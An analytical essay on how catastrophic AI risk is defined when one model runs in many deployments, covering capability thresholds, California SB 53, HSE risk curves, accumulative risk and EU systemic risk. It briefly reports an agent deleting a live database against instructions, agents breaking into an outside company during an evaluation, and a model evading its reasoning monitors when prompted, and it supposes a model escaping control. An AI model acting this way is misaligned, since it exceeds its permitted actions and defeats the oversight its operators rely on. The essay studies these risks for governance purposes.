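# Framing catastrophic risk when AI is spread across many different systems

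## Threat models for one AI model and for many systems

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the term for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. According to Bales, the best-explored mechanism is a highly capable AI that seeks power, acquires it, and then kills or disempowers humanity. In cybersecurity, a threat model usually implies an attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) therefore prefers the term "risk modeling", since some AI risks have no clear attacker. The broader sense of "threat model", with or without an attacker, suits AI operating across a whole economy.

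The meaning of "catastrophe" is less settled. Chin uses it for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Bales sets a far higher threshold, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and legislators have set their own.

Many of the best-known threat models centre on one AI. However, one respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought a growing ecosystem of narrow systems was more likely within five years than a single superintelligence. In this scenario, one system maximises profit, another maximises user engagement, and another manages a power grid. Threat models that consider only one AI would be incomplete in such a world.

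### One model in a bank, a hospital and a power company

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to a bank, a hospital, and a power company. The bank has it read loan applications and recommend a decision to a credit officer. The hospital has it draft discharge letters, which a doctor signs. The power company gives it live sensor readings and lets it open repair orders on its own.

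All three places use the same model, which is one set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A deployment is one model put to one use in one place, with its own tools, data, users and safeguards, so the example has one model and three deployments. Together they form a fleet, meaning many deployments that share a model or an operator. They are also heterogeneous because they differ in task, setting, users and safeguards, so a test of one provides limited evidence about another. If the hospital switched to a rival's model, the systems would also differ in model.

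The distinction between a model and its deployment matters because harm often depends on the deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. One of the platform's remedies was to separate the development database from the live one, which changed what the agent could reach without changing the model's weights.

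### The single-model frame

The single-model frame means assessing catastrophic risk by asking what one model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A developer names a dangerous capability, usually with a threat model in mind. Before release, it tests the model for that capability and compares the result with a threshold it should have set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer delays release and adds safeguards until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

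OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until the risks have been sufficiently minimised. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes the decision that followed.

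A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host machine, and gained full control of a hardened operating system after starting with an ordinary user's rights. OpenAI concluded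 that Astra met the threshold.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model itself acting outside its authority. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Automated classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It had also paused some training for two weeks and held back one large run until August 28.

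OpenAI released Astra on September 3. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. So the conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient was still a judgement by the company selling the model.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cyber evaluation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews account for how much access the model has at each stage, but they still cover only an individual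 model and the protections around it.

### The case for the frame

This approach has considerable advantages. Relatively few organisations can train a frontier model, but almost any can deploy one, so inspecting the developers is easier than inspecting every bank and hospital. Developers can also add a safeguard once for everyone who uses the model. If a developer trains its model to refuse to write attack code, banks, hospitals and power companies all get that safeguard, and none of them needs a cyber expert to check it.

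Legislative proposals in late 2026 relied on that point of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and government authority to block a model that fails independent tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit.

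Chin classes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a single-agent, linear risk, with a direct path from a capable model through a malicious person to mass casualties. The number of deployments hardly matters for this risk, because one is enough. It depends on whether the model can help, which a capability test addresses directly. If a model can't do the dangerous task even with good tools and many attempts, no deployment of that model can do it alone.

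This case has several weaknesses. Amodei's own essay refers to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, which weakens the claim that there are few developers to watch. Upstream control also weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and alter. Tests establish an upper limit on what a model can do only if the testers get its best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than a later deployment will. Choosing a metric is also hard. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture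 the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

For many systems, the most important objection to capability thresholds is that they don't measure risk per unit of use. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a capability threshold uses capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older safety-critical industries state likelihood and severity explicitly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At a hundred million flight-hours a year, that limit works out to an average of one such failure a decade. Because the limit is set per flight-hour, the expected number of failures rises with the amount of flying and is easy to calculate. A capability score isn't tied to any such unit, so the example model would score the same whether one hospital used it or ten thousand did.

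### Five ways for many systems to do large harm

None of the following routes needs a model that crosses a catastrophic threshold on its own.

**Unrelated harms can add up across many deployments.** Suppose a thousand hospitals use an AI model to write discharge letters, and once in 100,000 letters it makes a harmful error, such as leaving out a drug allergy. Each error is unrelated to the others. A hospital that writes 50,000 letters a year then harms one patient every two years on average, which its managers might never notice, but the thousand hospitals together harm about 500 patients a year. Testing the model could reveal the error rate if the test letters resemble the real ones. It could not reveal the exposure, which is the number of people, decisions or hours over which a deployment can do harm, and the total here is large mainly because of exposure.

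**A common cause.** One faulty update to the shared model stops loan decisions, discharge letters and repair orders on the same morning. Failures may be no more frequent over many years than before, but they now happen together, so a doctor who could have covered for one broken system faces several. Bales similarly argues that an AI that makes fewer errors than the people it replaces could still do more harm if its failures bring down an entire interconnected system. A test might catch the fault before release if somebody happened to try the right input, but Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list who depends on a model.

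**Interaction between systems.** A bank's AI system might cut a power company's credit after a blackout. The power company's system then postpones repairs to save cash, and the next blackout leads to a further credit cut. Both systems may be doing what their owners asked. For this kind of failure, Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly coupled systems can turn small failures into large ones even when each part appears to work as intended. Bales uses "interaction" somewhat differently, for kinds of harm rather than for machines. Disinformation and cyberattacks, for example, might together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. In both uses, the total effect is greater than the sum of the parts measured separately. Testing only the bank's system or only the power company's can't reveal the loop between them, because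 it depends on both. Testing several systems together could, but Ziosi and colleagues describe such multi-agent evaluations as underdeveloped.

**Combination of partial capabilities.** An attacker could have one system map the power company's network, a second write the attack code and a third compose the email that fools an engineer, even if none of the three could mount the attack alone. Each system would pass its own test, and the result would be accurate. Evaluators could test systems in combination, but a hundred available systems make 161,700 possible trios, so they would need a good guess about which ones to test. The World Internet Conference holds that frontier capabilities are already expanding from single models to systems of models, tools and environments, and that risks no longer come primarily from the outputs of a single model. The direction seems right, but the evidence given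 for the second claim is thinner. A voice-impersonation scam and the deleted database show that tools and settings matter, but neither shows several modest systems adding up to a dangerous one.

**Slow accumulation.** Over ten years the staff of the bank, the hospital and the power company lose the skill to work without the model, until an outage that would once have been a nuisance becomes an emergency. Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative risk" for harms that build up in this way until society can no longer absorb them. A test before release cannot detect this harm, because it develops over years of use as people stop doing the work themselves. Repeating the test for every new model helps little if the developer measures only the risk that model adds. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" pattern, in which each release looks hardly worse than the last one, or than a competitor's,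 while the absolute level of risk climbs. The World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring for effects that accumulate, and reserves pre-deployment tests for consequences that may be widespread and hard to reverse.

A real event can follow several of these routes at once. For instance, a bad update may be a common cause of failure in many systems, and the failures may then spread as systems interact. The error that a model test would have found may account for little of the final damage.

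Anyone assessing such a case has three questions to answer. The first is whether the single-model frame fits, meaning that a test of one model could have found the danger and a safeguard on that model could have stopped it. The second is what counts as the harm, which could be one event with a death toll, losses spread across many institutions, or a decline with no specific date. The third is how the risk adds up across deployments that differ in their exposure, in the damage each can do, and in how correlated their failures are.

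## How California law defines a catastrophe

In September 2025 California became the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI models. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which therefore largely determines which harms a developer must look for.

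The text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets several conditions for a catastrophic risk:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
- That activity will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
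- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

### Which models, and whose

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. The model must also be general enough to adapt to a wide range of tasks. A hundred specialised models that each took 10^25 operations would together use ten times the threshold, yet none of them would be a frontier model. The legislature recognised part of this gap in the act's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,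 may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The findings address what one smaller model could do, but not what many could do together.

A frontier developer is whoever trained the model or began to train it. The bank, the hospital and the power company in the earlier example therefore have no duties under SB 53. Their use of the model can still matter, because a developer "deploys" a model under the act when it makes the model available to a third party. This definition is broader than one model put to one use in one place, so California law might treat selling access to a thousand hospitals as one deployment.

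The act's chapter on whistleblower protection uses a wider version of the definition. It replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a term that has no computing threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, although the company has no duty to assess that model in its published framework.

### What the model has to do

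"Materially contribute" is a causal test that is fairly easy to meet, because the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. The act excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which implies that such harm can count if the model did. This is sensible, since nearly every real deployment connects a model to other software.

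The list of conduct excludes far more. Take the thousand hospitals whose AI systems together harm about 500 patients a year through mistakes in discharge letters. That is well over 50 victims, but leaving a drug allergy out of a letter doesn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. A careless error that kills someone would normally be negligence or manslaughter, and the only kind of killing the list mentions is murder. A doctor also signs each letter, so the hospitals could claim human oversight even if the doctor barely reads it.

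The act's definition covers the other routes to large-scale harm little better. A faulty update that stops many systems on the same morning is an accident, and the act does not list accidents. In the loop between the bank's credit decisions and the power company's repairs, both systems behave lawfully. The gradual loss of human skill involves no incident.

It is unclear whether the act covers even the attacker who combines three systems. The act applies if the attack uses a biological weapon and a frontier model gave expert-level help. If the attacker instead directs a cyberattack step by step, the attack had human oversight on a literal reading, so the clause on unsupervised conduct does not cover it. A court might read that clause more broadly, because the act's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern.

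SB 53 also has several exclusions. Information from a model doesn't count if people could already get something substantially similar from a public source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either, which would cover much military use. The act defines property as tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so shareholders' losses in an AI-driven market crash would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

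### Whether "single incident" applies to deaths

The act's definition lists deaths and injuries, then property damage, followed by the phrase "arising from a single incident". Grammatically, that phrase could apply to the property damage alone. US courts sometimes read a limiting phrase as covering only the words immediately before it, which lawyers call the last-antecedent rule. On this reading, a developer would have to assess any foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, however widely spread. The example of the thousand hospitals would qualify if enough patients died or were seriously injured.

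The rest of the sentence makes this reading hard to defend. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the things on the act's list of conduct, so if the single-incident condition applied only to property damage, the list would too. The act would then link biological weapons and murder only to property losses, while 51 deaths from any cause would be enough. It is much more plausible that the legislature wanted deaths, injuries and property losses all to arise from one incident.

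Summaries of the law often omit or blur these details. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* presents the harm threshold and the types of conduct as alternatives. Under that reading, a model that escaped its user's control and hurt nobody would meet the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This leaves out serious injuries, the types of conduct and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

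A harder problem is that the act doesn't define where one incident ends and another begins. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and disables equipment at 60 hospitals over six weeks, with one death at each. This could count as one incident, because there was a single escape, or as 60, because the fatal failures happened at different places and times. Insurers have long faced the same problem and define a single event in their contracts, but California's legislators left the question to the courts.

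### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025 required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. New York then amended the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way. The wording in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) has the same threshold of more than 50 people and the same phrase, "materially contribute".

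Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. Its main addition is a mandatory independent third-party audit, which California's legislators considered for SB 53 but dropped. An auditor can catch a developer's careless risk assessment, but audits don't add a new kind of harm to the definition, so the case of the thousand hospitals remains outside it in all three states. European Union law uses a different concept, systemic risk.

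### Two cases with the same average

A numerical example shows how much the single-incident condition matters. Suppose 1,000 AI deployments differ in their models, tasks and safeguards.

In case A, each deployment causes 0.1 deaths a year on average, and the failures are independent. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 deaths a year.

In case B, all the deployments depend on one shared component. It fails once every ten years on average, and each failure kills 1,000 people. The expected total is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 deaths a year.

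Both cases have the same average, but very different death tolls from year to year. If the deaths in case A follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent rare events), the standard deviation is 10, and almost every year has between 70 and 130 deaths. In case B, most years have none. With a one-in-ten chance of failure each year, about 35% of decades would pass without a death, and someone looking back on one of those decades might think the system was safe.

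Only case B can satisfy a single-incident test, although case A kills as many people in the long run and does so far more predictably. To qualify under SB 53, case B must also involve a kind of conduct the law covers, so an unsupervised cyberattack by the shared model could qualify but an ordinary software fault could not.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes several common meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences. By that definition, A and B are equally risky, so a law that covers only B needs some other reason to treat them differently.

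There are good reasons to worry more about B. A thousand casualties in one day can overwhelm a region's hospitals, and people die who would otherwise have lived. (Strictly speaking, those extra deaths belong in the total, so the averages are no longer equal.) The operators also can't learn from the first 50 deaths in time to prevent the other 950, whereas in case A they could, at least in principle, correct their systems as the deaths came in.

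This second advantage of case A may be small in practice. Each operator sees one death in ten years on average, which is too few to reveal a pattern, so somebody would have to pool the reports. SB 53's incident reporting would not pool reports of ordinary errors. A developer has to report even a single death if it results from losing control of a frontier model, but a wrong discharge letter involves no loss of control.

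### The F-N curve

Safety engineers show the difference between cases like A and B with a standard graph called an F-N curve, which plots F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N. If every fatal error in case A kills one person, then F(1) is 100 and F(2) is zero. In case B, F(N) is 0.1 for every N up to 1,000, and zero after that.

Adding up F(N) over all values of N gives the expected number of deaths a year, because an event with three deaths appears once each in F(1), F(2) and F(3). The sum is 100 in both cases. So the curve gives the average and also shows how the deaths are grouped into events.

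The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, used such curves to set a limit for industrial accidents. Its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes the limit as a guideline and warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so applying it to AI is only an analogy.

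HSE's limit combines a number of deaths (N) with a frequency (F). California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths, N = 51, but sets no frequency. Its only guidance on likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". Two developers could therefore agree that the yearly chance of an incident is one in 10,000 but disagree about whether it is a catastrophic risk.

HSE can also address case A through its limits on the risk to each individual. For members of the public, it regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If each deployment in case A affects 10,000 people, 0.1 deaths a year is a risk of one in 100,000 per person. That falls between the two limits, where HSE expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. SB 53 has no equivalent way to address many small risks.

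### Extra weight for large accidents

Regulators disagree about whether one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. A regulator who thinks it is worse can raise the number of deaths in each event to a power greater than one before adding the results. With a power of 1.5, case A still scores 100, since 1 to any power is 1. Case B scores 0.1 × 1,000^1.5, or about 3,160, more than 30 times as bad. The choice of power is a value judgement, and small changes in it greatly change the result.

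HSE's documents support both sides. *COMAH Safety Reports*, on the information that operators of hazardous sites must supply, quotes internal legal guidance that decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reports that research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to scale, and tells inspectors to prefer the expected number of deaths.

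The same guidance extends the limit for 50 deaths to other accident sizes along a line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic axes, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The limit for 1,000 or more deaths is therefore one in 100,000 a year, which case B exceeds by a factor of 10,000. A slope of −2 would be much stricter on large accidents, allowing 1,000 deaths only once in two million years.

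Public reactions don't settle the dispute, because they depend on more than the size of an accident. HSE describes a 1993 canoeing accident at Lyme Bay that killed four young people and led to a licensing scheme for adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. People evidently cared about who had died and who had been responsible for them. A fixed threshold of 50 can't reflect those concerns. Under SB 53, the 51st death also moves an incident from not counting at all to counting in full, which is a more extreme way of giving extra weight to large accidents than any of the curves.

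### Five thousand sites at the limit

A limit for each site can also permit a surprising number of accidents overall. Suppose 5,000 installations are each exactly at HSE's limit, a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 50 people. Together they would average one such accident a year. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%.

If the sites instead share a fault and always fail together, the average is still one accident a year, but all 5,000 happen at once, every 5,000 years, and at least 250,000 people die. An inspector who visits the sites one by one would find the same risk in both cases. Aviation's limit per flight-hour has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show whether a thousand aircraft would fail on the same day.

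The definition of a site therefore matters a lot. HSE treats all of a company's chemical units at one location as a single activity, and does the same for a cross-country pipeline or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. A railway is a good comparison for a fleet of AI deployments because both can harm people in many places while one operator remains responsible. If a regulator treated an AI fleet the same way, one limit would apply to the whole fleet, and the operator would have to divide it among the deployments. Systems from unrelated companies would be harder to handle because no single operator is responsible for all of them.

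### Harm that one model "directly" causes

AI companies defined catastrophe before California law did. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that is "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argues that this wording is too narrow. A family of models could exceed the threshold for catastrophe together even if each is below it alone. An attacker might combine models that had all passed their safety tests, or automation across many fields might add up to a danger that no single system poses. The phrase "directly caused" also leaves out indirect routes to catastrophe, such as advanced AI setting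 off an arms race between states.

The second half of Anthropic's definition also gives the wrong result when there are many similar systems to choose from. Suppose an attack needs three kinds of model, and a rival company sells an equally good substitute for each model the attacker uses. If any one model were unavailable, the attacker would buy the substitute and the attack would still happen. It is therefore false of each model that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without it", even though the attack needed all three kinds.

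The phrase "materially contribute" avoids this difficulty, since a model can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. California's law improves on the 2023 definition in this respect, and its harm thresholds are far lower. It only partly addresses the criticism about combined models, because a single frontier model must still do one of the listed things.

Kasirzadeh also objects that companies don't properly justify their numbers. A company with a risky model has an incentive to argue for a higher death threshold, and it is unclear who should have the authority to choose. The objection also applies to SB 53, whose findings give no reason for the number 50, although an elected legislature chose it in public. The criticism of "directly caused" concerns the 2023 text of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, including in 2026, and the criticism applies to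 a later version only if that version has the same restriction.

To find dangerous combinations, Kasirzadeh suggests simulators that predict how models will interact, though she cautions against using them as the only safeguard.

### One decisive event or a long decline

The disagreement about single events is older than AI law. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects), understands a catastrophe as one decisive event, as opposed to "any combination of events that is bad in sum". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive" for this reason. In the standard example, a superintelligent system pursues a badly chosen goal and takes over the resources humans need.

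Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller AI harms slowly build up until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Different AI systems first cause local damage, for instance in markets, elections or electricity supply. The damage spreads along the connections between those systems, and disruptions from separate sources start to reinforce each other. As this continues, society loses its ability to correct mistakes, so each new shock does more harm than it would have done earlier.

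Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, attackers exploit badly secured household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

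Kasirzadeh's story is a weaker example than her definition calls for, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. If the AI systems carried it out without human supervision, the attack could meet California's definition on its own. To show that accumulation matters, the story needs a trigger that a healthy society would survive, such as a two-day blackout in one region. Kasirzadeh's general statement of her view allows for such a "modest perturbation", but the story doesn't contain one.

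Ord's and Kasirzadeh's views are also more alike than their labels make them sound. Her account includes a decisive moment, the trigger, and he describes climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up. They could agree about the whole sequence of events and still disagree about which part to call the catastrophe. In practice, this affects prevention, because someone who regards the final event as the catastrophe will try to prevent cyberattacks, while someone concerned about the decline will also want hospitals to practise working without their computers.

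Case A is also not an example of accumulation in Kasirzadeh's sense. The deaths across the thousand deployments are independent, and a death in one hospital doesn't make the next hospital more fragile. The total harm is large because the deaths are frequent. A definition that covered decisive events and gradual collapse would still leave out 100 unconnected deaths a year.

### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

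Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and uses COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread quickly, but supply chains and economies largely recovered, so it is also evidence that connected societies can absorb a severe shock.

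She also discusses the complaint that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. She sees the complexity as an advantage because it is realistic and directs attention to early warning signs. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because her paper sets no critical thresholds and doesn't specify which signals would show that a society is close to one. Until someone specifies both, the hypothesis is hard to falsify. If society is still standing after 20 years of heavy AI use, a supporter can say that the trigger hasn't come yet.

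The idea could be tested on a smaller scale. A hospital could measure each year how long its staff need to resume safe care when the AI system goes down. If the time grows as the staff rely more on AI, the hospital is becoming more fragile. If it stays the same for ten years, the hypothesis is wrong about that hospital. One hospital's result would be little evidence about civilisation, but a hundred such measurements in different sectors would start to provide some.

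Another difficulty is showing that an AI system caused a harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) acknowledge this problem in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, which restates the accumulative view for everyday AI use. If a person becomes more isolated while talking to an AI assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. They cite a four-week experiment on chatbot use by Fang and colleagues, in which the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference to the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them.

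Li and colleagues model their approach on social media research. Every post in a person's feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows only a narrow range of views, and approval from others can make people express more outrage the next time. An AI assistant could have similar effects if it keeps agreeing with a user's interpretation of a quarrel and remembers which explanations the user liked. A reviewer who checks each reply separately would miss the problem, which Li and colleagues call "trajectory neglect". They use the comparison to raise research questions and don't claim that AI assistants have the same effects.

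The remaining worry is that almost any social harm could count as accumulative. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, unemployment and violations of rights, and could easily include more. She says that not all social risks have existential implications, but she doesn't give a test for telling which ones do. Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy by requiring anyone who claims an accumulative harm to name a specific adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. They also point out that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because the order and repetition of events must make a difference.

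This makes the hypothesis more precise and more modest. The outcomes that Li and colleagues discuss, such as weaker judgement and loss of privacy, can be measured in individual users but are much less severe than the collapse of a civilisation. Li and colleagues accept this and explicitly decline to rank accumulative risks as equal in severity to existential ones. Evidence is therefore most likely to be found for these individual harms, while their link to catastrophe remains a conjecture.

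### The case for a narrow legal definition

These problems would be serious in a statute. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but a gradual loss of trust or skill has no date of discovery. The state can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That is fair only if developers and courts can tell whether such a statement is true. Proving that a developer had misdescribed its contribution to the decline of democracy would be much harder than counting 51 casualties of one incident.

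A narrow definition also matches what developers control. They can put safeguards on their own models but have little influence over how many hospitals use a competitor's product or whether a bank's system reacts badly to a power company's. Duties to manage such risks would fit better with the organisations that run the systems, or with a regulator that can see several of them.

Another advantage of a narrow definition is that it blocks fewer local rules. SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from making their own new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but they can still address many everyday harms from AI because these fall outside the definition. The act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws.

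Politics also shaped SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill from the same senator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as much narrower, and lists ways legislators narrowed it further to address opposition. They removed models below the computing threshold, added the exclusion for share prices, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". A bill that covered every way AI systems might jointly do harm would probably have been less likely to pass, and if it had failed, New York and Illinois would have had no California law to copy.

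The argument is convincing for a law about a few companies and their most capable models, but it gives no reason to think that this law covers all the ways AI could kill large numbers of people. The legislature also has no regular occasion to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it is not required to do the same for "catastrophic risk".

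Kasirzadeh's proposal doesn't require a single broad definition either. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. SB 53 could provide a modest version of that central oversight. For case A, a state could keep the definition as it is and require hospitals and other operators to report AI-related deaths to one office, which would add them up.

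## How European Union law defines systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission explains that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. In the earlier example, the bank's loan assistant, the hospital's letter-writing tool and the power company's repair tool are three systems built on one model.

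European Union law applies the term "systemic risk" to models and "high risk" to systems. A model can therefore pose a systemic risk even if none of its uses is high-risk, and a high-risk use can run on a model that the law does not classify as posing a systemic risk.

### The most capable models

Article 3(65) of the Act, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, defines systemic risk in three parts:

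- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

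The definition can cover many harms that California's SB 53 leaves out, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require a single incident, but it does restrict where the harm can come from.

Economists usually define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term to research on banking crises and cite Kaufman and Scott for this standard definition. A bank's size matters to that risk, but so do its debts to other banks. The AI Act instead bases its definition on what one kind of component can do.

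Since "most advanced" is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. When notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that its model lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk for other reasons, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

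The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models above it. *Recital 111* lists factors the Commission should weigh, including the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of business and end users. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

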